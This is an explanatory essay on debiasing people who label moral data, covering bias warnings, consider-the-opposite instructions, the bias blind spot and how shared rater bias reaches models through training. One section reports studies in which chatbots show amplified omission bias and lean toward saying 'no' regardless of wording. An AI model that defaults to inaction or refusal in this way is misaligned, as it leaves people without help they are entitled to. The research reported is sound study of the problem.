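# Bias warnings and consider-the-opposite instructions for people who label moral data

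## What it means to debias a moral label

AI developers pay people, called annotators or raters, to judge text. An annotator reads an item, consults written guidelines and records a verdict, such as that an act was wrong, a driver deserves blame, a comment is offensive or a reply is acceptable. That verdict is a moral label. Sometimes the annotator is a language model working from the same kind of guidelines. Human annotators have ordinary human biases, and whoever writes the guidelines can easily add two remedies. A bias warning tells raters that a bias exists, and may also name it and say which way it shifts judgments. A consider-the-opposite instruction asks them to look for reasons why their first verdict could be wrong. Psychologists have studied both for more than forty years, mostly on questions unrelated to morals. It is much less clear whether either one changes moral labels, or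 only how sure raters feel about them.

### How a shared bias gets into a model

Projects often send each item to several annotators and keep the majority verdict, or the average if the label is a rating. Developers use some of these labels to test models and others to train them. They can train a classifier to reproduce the verdicts. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters choose the better of two chatbot replies, a second model is trained to predict those choices, and the chatbot is adjusted until its replies score well with the second model. Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, describe crowd labels as common practice for both training and evaluation, and note that bias in the labels can pass into the model. They worry less about lazy or distracted annotators than about informed, well-meaning ones whose labels diverge in a consistent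 way.

That worry rests on the difference between noise and bias. As Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer put it, human judgments do more than fluctuate at random around an ideal; they also err systematically. Random scatter is noise. A systematic pull by something that should not count is bias. Voting deals well with the former and badly with the latter. Suppose the right label for an item is "acceptable", and annotators judge independently. If each one slips at random 30% of the time, adding annotators soon fixes the label. If something in the item pulls all of them toward "wrong", so that each errs 60% of the time, adding annotators makes matters worse:

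| Annotators voting | Majority wrong, random slips (30% each) | Majority wrong, shared pull (60% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

A weaker pull does less harm to a yes-or-no label. If it raises each annotator's error rate from 30% to only 45%, the majority of 25 is still wrong about 31% of the time, but the majority of a large enough group would almost certainly be right. Adding raters doesn't remove the bias from an average rating. If a shared pull adds half a point to everyone's rating on a seven-point scale, the mean of a thousand raters is still half a point too high.

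### Omission bias in people and in language models

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting more harshly than equal harm done by failing to act. Language models seem to have more of it than people do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a range of language models and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. On the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

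Two further studies, with 474 and 491 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. The omission bias remained, and most models also leaned toward "no" whatever the question, so a change of wording could reverse their advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in scenarios the researchers adapted from a Reddit forum, the average difference between answers to the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. On questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required only inaction.

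Cheung and colleagues suspect that the extra bias comes from fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Their fourth study compared three versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. Neither bias was strong in the raw version or in Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The extra bias therefore comes from something specific to chatbot fine-tuning, not from fine-tuning in general. They conclude that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI".

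This is suggestive, but the evidence comes from one model family, and the comparison does not separate the effect of raters' labels from other influences on a chatbot, such as the developer's rules about caution. The pull toward inaction also varies among chatbots. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* gave two OpenAI models the trolley problem, which asks whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from several people onto one. Over 1,000 trials each, GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and the reasoning model o1-mini 99.2%. Newer models have since replaced all of these models.

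The more lasting point for annotation is Maier's comment to Dolan that asking people how good a model's replies seem will not expose biases of this sort. A rater who sees one reply to one wording cannot tell that the other wording would have reversed it, so somebody has to compare the replies to both wordings to find the bias.

### The bias gap

Take two versions of a case that differ only in a feature that should not count. The bias gap, G, is the difference between the labels that raters give to them. To measure what a guideline achieves, compare the gap with and without it:

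share removed = 1 − G(with guideline) / G(without guideline)

Suppose a nurse either hands a patient the wrong drug, or sees the wrong drug on the tray and lets the patient take it. The nurse's knowledge and the harm are the same in both cases. Without a sentence about omission bias in the guidelines, 70% of raters label the first case "seriously wrong" and 50% the second, so G is 20 points. With the sentence, the figures are 64% and 52%, so G falls to 12 points and the sentence has removed 1 − 12/20, or 40%, of the bias. A share of zero means that the sentence did not change the gap, and a negative share means that it widened it. A share above 100% means that raters overcorrected, so that more of them label the second case "seriously wrong" than the first.

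The ratio can mislead. A guideline that makes every rater ten points harsher on both versions changes many labels but leaves G unchanged. When the original gap is tiny, going from two points to one counts as "half removed", though with a small sample it may be due to chance.

G is also a net figure. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 paired dilemmas to test language models for omission bias. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend knows how to end its life humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the driver must decide whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the driver must decide whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" to both favours inaction, since the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as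 omission bias, and "yes" to both as action bias. One "yes" and one "no" is consistent, because both answers favour the same outcome for the deer.

The gap is the share of answers that lead to the deer's death in the second version, minus the share in the first. Consistent pairs cancel, so the gap equals the omission-bias rate minus the action-bias rate. Omission-bias rates ranged from 6.3% to 55% across the eight models. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest, but its action-bias rate was 22.7%, so its gap is about −16 points, a bias toward acting. A model with a rate of 20% for each bias would have a gap of zero but give inconsistent answers on 40% of pairs.

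When each person sees only one version, as in many experiments, researchers can measure only the net gap, G. This is a smaller problem for training data, because aggregating labels reduces contradictions that run in opposite directions across a crowd, much as it reduces noise. The shift that people share remains in the aggregated label, and G measures that shift.

Lee and colleagues also tried changing the prompt, which is roughly a language model's equivalent of a guideline. Asking the model to state the relevant moral principle in one sentence and then apply it lowered the average omission-bias rate. Action bias rose somewhat, however, so part of the improvement was a shift toward the opposite error. Asking the model to give a tentative answer, argue against it and answer again raised the omission-bias rate. They explain that a model that has already chosen inaction uses the extra reasoning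 to justify it. This result doesn't show whether people do the same.

### Judging labels without an answer key

Most research on debiasing has had an independent standard for scoring responses as right or wrong. For example, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, could score answers about probability against logic and statistics. Moral labels, such as a rating of how blameworthy a nurse is, mostly lack such a standard.

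The bias gap partly avoids this problem because it requires no verdict on either version, only the premise that the difference between them should not count. But that premise is itself a moral claim. Few people would dispute it when the versions differ in the defendant's race, but many philosophers would when they differ in whether someone causes harm or allows it, since they hold that doing harm is worse. A rater who declines to interfere with the deer in either version may be following a principle about interference, and Lee and colleagues caution that their measure does not show that either action or inaction is morally better.

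One response is to judge each person by their own morality. *Towards Enhancing Moral Agency through Subjective Moral Debiasing* begins with a simple version of this idea, in which an act is a "subjective moral error" if it frustrates the agent's own moral ends. For example, Rachael, who opposes racial discrimination, is choosing between two job applicants. She would have hired Shauntel, who is African-American, if she hadn't known the applicants' races, but an unconscious association leads her to favor Katie, who is white. Rachael has made a mistake by her own moral standards, and we can say so without settling which morality is true.

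The simple version has trouble with people whose ends rest on false beliefs. Justine believes in retributive justice and wrongly thinks that Iona is a murderer, so sentencing Iona to death serves the ends Justine actually has. It would be odd to conclude that no moral error occurred. The paper therefore replaces the actual agent with an idealised one, who knows the relevant facts and has any other improvements, such as calm or impartiality, that the actual agent would accept as authoritative. Without this last condition, a theorist could give Justine maximal reverence for authority, and the resulting standard might be one she would not recognise as hers.

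This definition is attractive but hard to use for scoring labels, because no one can consult an idealised annotator. A rough substitute would be to ask raters, away from any particular case, whether the feature ought to count, and then see whether their labels depend on it. If two raters showed the same gap between their labels for acts and omissions, the gap would then count as an error for a rater who thinks the two are equivalent but not for one who thinks acts are worse. A developer may not care about this distinction. If the guidelines state that omissions count the same as acts, they serve as a partial answer key, and a rater who departs from them has made an error for the purposes of the project, whatever the rater personally believes.

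### Where a guideline sentence fits

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four debiasing strategies in 1982, which Yoon and colleagues list as follows:

1. Warn people that bias is possible.
2. Describe the direction in which it may pull.
3. Give feedback on their judgments.
4. Train them at length, with coaching.

The guideline sentence "Personal views can distort your labels" uses the first strategy, and "Raters tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions" uses the second. A guideline sentence can't provide the remaining strategies, feedback and coaching, because they require somebody to look at what the rater did and respond to it. Yoon and colleagues report that information alone can work, but that the most effective programmes add personal feedback and more extensive training. Feedback is harder to give on moral labels because they have no answer key.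 A trainer can tell a student that a probability estimate is wrong, but telling an annotator that a moral verdict is wrong takes either a rule in the guidelines or a second version of the case to compare with the first.

The consider-the-opposite instruction does not fit well on Fischhoff's list because it gives no information about any bias. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, class it as a change of processing strategy, separate from efforts to improve people's ability or motivation and from efforts to restructure the decision. Both bias warnings and this instruction try to improve the rater's judgment without changing the task. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) trace this approach to another of Fischhoff's distinctions, between attributing a bias to the person and attributing it to the task. Someone who blamed the task would delete the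 irrelevant feature from the item before any annotator saw it.

For a debiasing instruction to work, the rater must notice the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust the response. Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, who in 1994 gave the name "mental contamination" to unwanted influences on judgment, set out these conditions. If any one of them is not met, the correction goes wrong.

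A warning helps raters notice their own bias, though less than one would hope, because people see bias in others more readily than in themselves (the bias blind spot). It may also make raters want to correct the bias. The third condition is knowing the bias's direction and size. A warning can name the direction, but hardly any guideline could state the size, which varies from rater to rater and item to item. Raters have to guess the size, and a bad guess leaves some of the bias in place or overcorrects. Wilson and Brekke's survey of studies that forewarned people, quoted in Econlib (2010), found seemingly contradictory results. In some studies awareness removed the bias, and in others people adjusted too little. Gautam and Srinath also warn that annotation instructions may inadvertently prime workers for or against particular content, and a warning about bias is one such instruction.

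The last condition, being able to adjust, is easier to meet for a label than for a feeling. Axt and To describe a mock-jury experiment in which participants read unflattering information about a defendant in an assault case and were then told to ignore it because it was inadmissible. Compared with participants who had never seen the information, they still thought he was more aggressive, but they were no more likely to find him guilty. The verdict is the relevant result for an annotation project, which records only the label, though a null result like this needs a large sample before it carries much weight.

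## Warnings about bias and the bias blind spot

When raters read in their guidelines that people judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, they have to decide whether this applies to their own labels. Most people who read such statements think they apply mainly to others. Pronin, Lin and Ross named this tendency in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002) and tested it in surveys and experiments.

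### What people admit after reading about a bias

Twenty-four Stanford students read short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used the neutral words "effect" and "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at a mean of 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. They rated themselves lower on all eight biases.

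Stanford students may have good grounds to think they reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80. It disappeared for three other failings: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (expecting to finish a task sooner than one will). A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport, with a longer list of biases, showed a similar pattern. Travellers claimed to be less biased than other travellers only on biases that people seldom notice in themselves.

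The biases that are hard to catch were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so the surveys can't show whether people miss them because they are hard to notice or because they are unflattering. Pronin and colleagues think the two reinforce each other. Biases in moral labels are probably hard to catch, because a rater who is too lenient toward omissions may never find out, whereas someone who plans too optimistically learns this by missing a deadline.

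In the second study, people read about a bias just after showing it. Ninety-one Stanford students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 of them rated themselves better than average overall. On the next page they read that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average. The researchers then asked how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, 24% expected a less flattering result, 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

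Some of the students who stood by their ratings may have been right, so the share who denied bias, 76%, may be too high an estimate of how many were blind to it. At most 46 students could have been better than average, meaning in the upper half of the group, yet 60 denied any bias, so at least 14 were wrong about where they stood.

In the third study, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair that their score was at the 80th percentile and the other that theirs was at the 30th. In 15 pairs, the successful student rated the test as more valid than the unsuccessful one did. All the students then read that people tend to think well of tests they do well on, and judged how much their own score had influenced their opinion of the test and how much their partner's score had influenced their partner's. On a seven-point scale, students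 in those 15 pairs rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves. Nearly all of the difference came from the successful students, who rated it at 5.00 for their partner and 3.67 for themselves. The unsuccessful students rated both about the same.

A project manager who asks annotators at the end of a batch whether bias affected their labels should therefore put little weight on the answer. Professional experience may not make people much better at noticing their own bias. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) report in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that forensic experts see bias as a problem in other forensic experts but see much less of it in their own judgments.

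### Why people look for bias and find none

Pronin and colleagues propose that people have no direct access to the processes that bias them. People who wonder whether a judgment of theirs was biased search their thoughts and motives, find only reasons that seem good, and conclude that the judgment was fair. They cannot search other people's thoughts this way, so they judge others by their actions and by what they know about human behaviour. Pronin calls people's undue trust in searching their own thoughts the introspection illusion.

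Pronin and Kugler tested the idea in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). Their participants gave more weight to introspection than to behaviour when they assessed bias in themselves, but not when they assessed it in others. The researchers also tried teaching people about the illusion. According to Knowt's *The Introspection Illusion*, a set of student notes, students who read an article called "Unaware of Our Unawareness", about how much of behaviour is automatic, showed no blind spot afterwards.

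This is a large effect for one article, but the study measured how biased the students thought they were. People can become more modest about their judgments without changing them. The same caution applies to a video game that other researchers built to reduce the blind spot.

Mandel and colleagues found less support for the introspection account. For each of six biases, they asked 404 people how much they had tried to "get inside" the head of the person they were judging and how much they had considered the way people generally behave. Pronin and Kugler's participants had relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on general behaviour when judging others. Mandel and colleagues' participants relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. Leaning toward introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in people's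 blind spots.

They favour a more mundane explanation. Participants in these studies rate the average respondent just after reading that people in general show a bias. To agree with what they have read, they have to rate that person as biased, but they can rate themselves either way. In the first of the two experiments, 74% of people rated the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, and only 50% rated themselves above it. If this explanation is right, the blind spot is partly an artefact of the questionnaire. It would explain why Pronin's first group of students rated their own parents as no more biased than themselves.

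Other results fit this explanation less well. After the first survey, Pronin and colleagues changed "people" to "some people" in their descriptions to reduce this pressure, but a gap remained. In the experiment with pairs, the partner was a particular person whose score and opinion the student could see.

This dispute matters more for theory than for guidelines, because on either account, raters who read that "raters tend to" do something can easily think it describes other raters.

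Hiring cleverer raters would not solve the problem of the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on several measures of thinking, including self-reported scores on a college admissions test, had slightly larger blind spots. The size of people's blind spots was generally unrelated to how they did on tests of the biases themselves. Mandel and colleagues used a test of cognitive ability instead of self-reported scores, and found that it had a correlation of .20 with the blind spot in both of their experiments. Abler people showed less of some biases, such as judging a decision by its outcome, but not of others, such as the halo effect (letting one good quality influence the judgment of the rest). Their smaller biases did not account for their larger blind spots.

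### A general warning against a named one

People might adjust their next judgment after a warning without admitting that the last one was biased, so researchers have to measure the judgments themselves. Jordan Axt and several colleagues have done this with a task in which people accept or reject applicants for an honour society, aiming to accept half. Project Implicit, which runs online studies of social bias, explains the design to its participants. Some applicants have slightly better academic credentials than others. Within each of these groups, half of the photographs show attractive people and half show less attractive ones. The photographs should not count, so researchers can check each decision against the applicant's credentials.

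Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination* (2019), separate bias from noise in this task with signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing decisions under uncertainty. For each kind of applicant, let H be the share of better-qualified applicants that a participant accepts and F the share of worse-qualified ones. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

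sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the participant tells better applicants from worse ones, so low sensitivity means a lot of noise. The criterion measures how reluctant the participant is to accept anyone. Suppose a participant accepts 70% of the better-qualified attractive applicants and 40% of the worse-qualified ones, but only 60% and 30% of the less attractive applicants. Sensitivity is 0.78 for both groups. The criterion is −0.136 for attractive applicants and +0.136 for less attractive ones, so the participant holds less attractive applicants to a higher standard. The bias is the difference between the two criteria, 0.27.

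Axt, Casola and Nosek (2019), in *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias*, ran seven preregistered studies with more than 7,000 people in all. Participants judged applicants who differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Some participants read a request to avoid bias on one of these features, identified by name. Others read a request to avoid many possible social biases, or a warning about bias that named no feature.

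A request that named a feature reduced bias on that feature, with an average effect of r = .095. The effect on the feature that the request left out was r = .006, or practically nothing. Axt and colleagues also found that the broader requests and alerts did not consistently reduce bias.

The effect of the named request is reliable but small. If the two groups were the same size and their scores roughly normal, an r of .095 would put them about a fifth of a standard deviation apart. A random person from the warned group would then show less bias than a random person from the unwarned group about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. These figures don't measure the share of bias removed, which also depends on how large the bias was without the request.

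Axt's earlier dissertation, *The Impact of Awareness on Reducing Social Bias in Behavior* (2017), helps to show which part of a warning reduces bias. Four well-known interventions each reduced favouritism toward attractive applicants. All four made people aware that applicants differed on an irrelevant feature and asked them to be fair. When Axt tested these two ingredients separately, only awareness reduced the bias. Making people aware of one irrelevant feature did not reduce bias based on another.

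Most people probably don't need an appeal to be fair, but they seem not to know where to look for bias. Axt and To report that 91% of more than 33,000 visitors to Project Implicit's racial attitudes task in 2021 scored above the midpoint on a scale of personal motivation to respond without prejudice toward Black people.

*Understanding mechanisms behind discrimination using diffusion decision modeling* examines how awareness of a bias changes decisions. In a diffusion model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. Across two studies with more than 4,500 people, participants leaned toward attractive applicants from the start and then counted attractiveness as evidence of being qualified. Raising participants' awareness of the bias reduced how much they counted attractiveness as evidence. Asking them to deliberate more raised the threshold, so they gathered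 more evidence before deciding.

Axt and Lai similarly found that asking people not to favour a particular group reduced bias but not noise, while changing how much time they had affected noise but not bias. A request that combined the two reduced both. This is useful for annotation because a warning that names a specific bias can reduce bias, which majority voting cannot fix.

### How far the difference holds

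The evidence that general warnings fail is stronger than the evidence that named ones work. Axt and To review several general warnings that failed. In one experiment, people asked to be "objective and unbiased" still interpreted evidence to suit their prior beliefs. In another, people answering trivia questions read an example of overconfidence and were told to do everything they could to avoid it, but remained just as overconfident. In the applicant task, a message listing age, attractiveness, gender identity and race as possible sources of bias made no difference, although the relevant bias was on the list.

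Warnings that name a specific bias also failed in two studies. Jaeger, Todorov and colleagues (2020), in *Can we reduce facial biases?*, studied hypothetical sentencing decisions, in which people tend to be harsher on defendants whose faces look untrustworthy. The researchers told participants that such impressions have nothing to do with how people behave, and warned them not to use facial features. Participants relied on the faces as much as before. In a study of hiring, *Reducing Physical Attractiveness Bias*, participants still preferred attractive applicants after a warning about bias.

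Axt and To, like Wilson and Brekke, suggest that people need to know a bias's direction and size to correct for it. The features may also differ. Participants can see which applicants are attractive, so they know which decisions to reconsider. But the impression that a face is untrustworthy may feel like an insight into the person, and so seem to be a reason for the decision.

Warnings that name a specific bias may also work well for attractiveness, because people don't usually think of it. PsyPost's *People readily spot gender and race bias but often overlook discrimination* reports research by the psychologists Bastian Jaeger, Gabriele Paolacci and Johannes Boegershausen, who found that people seem to tolerate discrimination by attractiveness largely because they fail to notice it. A warning about race might do less, because most annotators have already heard it many times.

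The evidence is more encouraging for attitudes than for decisions. Axt and To describe a study in which Jewish and Palestinian Israeli students read a short text on naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is and that people who disagree must be biased. Right-wing participants on both sides then became more willing to call the other side's views legitimate. That text, too, described one specific bias. Moral labels lie somewhere between attitudes and selection decisions, so neither body of evidence applies to them directly.

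### When people correct too much

A warning can also make people overcorrect. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) showed this in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, with an experiment closer to moral labelling than the applicant task. The 83 students, two of whom were later excluded, believed that they were doing several unrelated tasks. In the first, they heard tones and wrote down the words that came before them. For some students, four of these words were synonyms of "friendly" or "helpful", and for others they were synonyms of "dishonourable". After a distracting number task, the students heard a story about Thomas, a research assistant with access to faculty desks. A friend who had already failed an exam begged him for some of the questions, and Thomas gave them to him, which could be seen as helpful or dishonest.

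Before the story, half of the students answered four questions about the tone task, such as how many adjectives they had heard. These questions contained no warning about bias. They only brought the earlier words back to mind. The students then rated Thomas on nine-point scales, on which higher numbers here mean a more favourable view:

| Rating | Reminded of the words? | Heard "friendly" words | Heard "dishonourable" words | Gap |
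|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeable | No | 6.10 | 4.95 | +1.15 |
| Helpful, not dishonest | No | 6.15 | 4.60 | +1.55 |
| Likeable | Yes | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |
| Helpful, not dishonest | Yes | 5.65 | 6.91 | −1.26 |

Without the reminder, the ratings moved toward the words, and with it they moved away by about as much. The reminder reduced the gap in likeability by 217% and the gap in helpfulness by 181%, where a 100% reduction would have eliminated the gap.

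Strack and colleagues think the students were probably correcting on purpose, and they distinguish two ways of doing so. A person can set the suspect information aside and form the judgment again from the rest, but this only works if there is other information that it has not influenced. Otherwise, the person can keep the impression and shift the answer in the opposite direction, which requires guessing the size of the influence. People seem to overestimate the influence when it is unfavourable. The reminder raised Thomas's likeability by 2.00 points among students who had heard the "dishonourable" words, and lowered it by only 0.50 among those who had heard the "friendly" ones.

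Strack and colleagues point to the same asymmetry among mock jurors. In a 1980 experiment by Hatvany and Strack, jurors who learned that incriminating evidence was invalid found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. In a 1982 study by Shaffer and Case, some jurors read information hinting that the defendant was gay. The less dogmatic jurors were more lenient toward him than toward a heterosexual defendant, perhaps because they were trying not to be prejudiced. An annotator who reads a warning about bias against some group might be similarly lenient when labelling comments by its members.

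How raters correct for bias also affects which of their other judgments a project can trust. If raters only shift their answers, Strack and colleagues expect the original influence to persist in other judgments of the same person. A rater might soften the label for blame but still give a biased rating of character, which the warning did not mention. The experiment doesn't settle this. The students also described Thomas in their own words, and the reminder removed the gap in how favourable these descriptions were without reversing it.

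An average can hide such errors. Suppose a bias adds half a point to every rating. After a warning, 60% of raters think it does not apply to them and change nothing, while the other 40% subtract a full point. The average error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but every rating is still half a point too high or too low. A project that collects only one rating per item would therefore be no more accurate than before.

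### What a guideline would need to contain

To have a reasonable chance of changing labels, a warning has to identify the feature that labelers should ignore and the direction in which it biases their labels. "Be objective" and "watch for your own biases" do neither, and the experiments give little reason to expect them to work. A long list of biases is not much better, so a project with several known problems would probably do better to show each warning beside the items it concerns.

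A project can also use paired cases to measure the size of the bias and report it to raters. In the nurse example, the guidelines might read: "In our trials, 70% of raters called the harmful act seriously wrong and only 50% called the equally harmful omission seriously wrong. For this project, the two count the same." This also guards against overcorrection, because it gives raters a target (the same label for both) instead of telling them to lean the other way. But raters can't adjust a yes-or-no label by 20 points, so the warning can only change a label when the rater was already close to choosing the other one.

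Following Pronin and Kugler, the guidelines could add that a rater who looks inward for the bias will probably not find it. This sentence would be easy to add, though their experiment tested people's views of themselves rather than their decisions.

People can only warn raters about biases they know of, and Axt's results give no reason to expect that a warning about one bias will protect against others. A developer who warns raters about omission bias but has never checked whether their labels also depend on the defendant's looks should assume that any bias from looks is as strong as before.

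## Asking people to consider the opposite

A consider-the-opposite instruction gives raters a task, whereas a warning that their labels may be biased leaves them to work out what to do about it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) made the instruction well known through the experiments in *Considering the opposite*. They proposed that several biases in social judgment all arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs.

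### A question to ask oneself instead of a request to be fair

Their first experiment, on evidence about capital punishment, built on an earlier one. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read two studies of whether it deters murder, one with evidence that it does and one with evidence that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the results for half of the readers, so each method appeared with each finding. Readers tended to accept the study that agreed with them and find fault with the other, whichever method it used.

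In 1984, the researchers told some readers to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, as they went along, whether they would have given a study the same rating if it had found the opposite. The request to be fair had little effect, and those readers still favoured the study that suited them. The readers who asked themselves the question showed less bias.

The second experiment was about personality. People who want to find out whether a stranger is an extravert tend to ask questions such as how the stranger would liven up a party, which even an introvert would answer like an extravert. Here too, considering the opposite reduced the bias more than a request to be fair did. Across the two experiments, the researchers got people to consider the opposite by telling them to and by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

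The comparison with the request to be fair also helps rule out the possibility that participants were only trying to please the researchers. If they had been, the request to be fair should have worked better than the instruction to consider the opposite, because it makes what the researchers hope to see more obvious.

The evidence is still fairly thin. Only 150 people took part in Lord and colleagues' two experiments, split across several conditions. The readers also rated the quality of research, not whether executing people is wrong. The 1979 experiment is also famous for a second finding, which has held up less well, that both sides became more extreme after reading the same mixed evidence. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (*Psychological Science*, 1996) found that people sometimes move from a moderate position to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

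Asking raters to consider the opposite is appealing for annotation because it makes them imagine the second half of a paired case. A guideline could ask, "Would you have given this label if the nurse had let the patient take the wrong drug instead of handing it over?" But the person writing that question must already know that the difference between acts and omissions is the problem, so in practice the question is a warning about a specific bias. A rater who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it can also sincerely answer "no" and leave the label as it is.

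### Why people need to be asked for contrary reasons

Another form of the instruction asks for reasons why the first judgment could be wrong, without mentioning any feature of the case. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain why this might help. They studied anchoring, in which a number people have just considered pulls their own estimate toward it. In their account, someone who has to say whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first tests whether it might cost about 40,000. This brings to mind facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts are the easiest to recall when the person makes an estimate, so it ends up too close to 40,000.

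On this account, effort and good intentions don't help much because the person is reasoning sensibly from one-sided facts. Mussweiler and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Timothy Wilson and others, in which people still showed the anchoring effect after they were warned about it and told its direction. If the account is right, people need the missing facts, and asking for reasons against the number should supply those facts.

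An experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers. He said that his girlfriend had dented it and that he wasn't sure it was worth repairing. He told half of them that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and the other half 5,000. He then asked whether that price was too high or too low, and what they thought the car was worth. Before the last question, he told half of each group that a friend thought the price was too low (for 2,800) or too high (for 5,000), and asked what could be said against the price.

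| Price the owner suggested | Average estimate | Average estimate after giving reasons against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

Giving reasons removed 67% of the gap (1 − 347/1,043) among experts who had the car in front of them and at least five years in the trade. There were only 15 experts in each group, so the true share could be a good deal smaller or larger. The friend's opinion may also have affected the estimates, because an expert who hears that somebody else thinks 5,000 marks is too much has learned something about the price and may lower the estimate for that reason alone. Mussweiler and colleagues consider the related possibility that the friend's remark merely made it polite to disagree with a customer. They reply that experts who gave more reasons against the high price also tended to give lower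 estimates, which politeness would not explain. That correlation was weak (r = −.39) and not statistically significant by the usual standard.

In their second experiment, thirty-one students estimated how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election, and how likely the opposition leader, Oskar Lafontaine, was to become a candidate. Each student first compared one of these chances with 80% and the other with 20%, and was told that the numbers were random. Some students then listed three reasons why the event would happen, some listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and some listed none.

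Reasons moved the estimates in the expected direction. But students who listed reasons on the same side for both questions showed about as much anchoring as students who listed none, because the reasons raised or lowered both estimates and left a gap between them. Only reasons that opposed the number closed the gap, and they reversed it. Without reasons, estimates after the high number were 0.76 standard deviations above those after the low one. When the reasons went against the number in each case, estimates after the high number were 0.38 below. Each group had about ten students, so the size of the reversal is a rough figure, but it looks like the overcorrection that warnings can cause.

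If a guideline asks every rater to think of reasons why an act might be acceptable, labels for both versions of a case will probably become more lenient, and the bias gap between them may not change. A better guideline would ask raters to argue against whatever verdict they first reached.

That wording has its own problem, which is that some raters will change their labels just because they were asked to think again. In the nurse example, 70% of raters called the act seriously wrong and 50% said the same of the omission. If one rater in ten then switches at random, the figures become 66% and 50%, and the gap falls from 20 points to 16. In general, if a share p of raters switch at random, the instruction seems to remove a share 2p of the bias, although nobody's judgment has improved and the majority verdict on the act is the same. A project could check for this by asking some raters only to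 look at the item again and seeing whether their gap shrinks as much.

Mussweiler and colleagues argue that considering the opposite is easier than correcting for a bias after a warning, because people don't have to guess the bias's direction or size. They only have to want an accurate answer and know that something may be distorting it. The researchers add in a footnote that the instruction can make an accurate judgment worse if there was no bias to correct.

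### Confidence moves more reliably than answers

The best early evidence on contrary reasons concerns people's confidence in their answers. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and then stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. People are well calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time when they say 70%, and likewise for other values. Most people are overconfident, meaning their average stated probability is higher than the share of questions they get right.

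In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions in the ordinary way. For ten more, they first filled in a table with every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. In the second experiment, people chose an answer first and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. The table below shows the results without and then with the reasons:

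| What people wrote | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, before answering | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 |
| One reason against, after answering | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 |
| One reason for, after answering | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 |
| One of each, after answering | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 |

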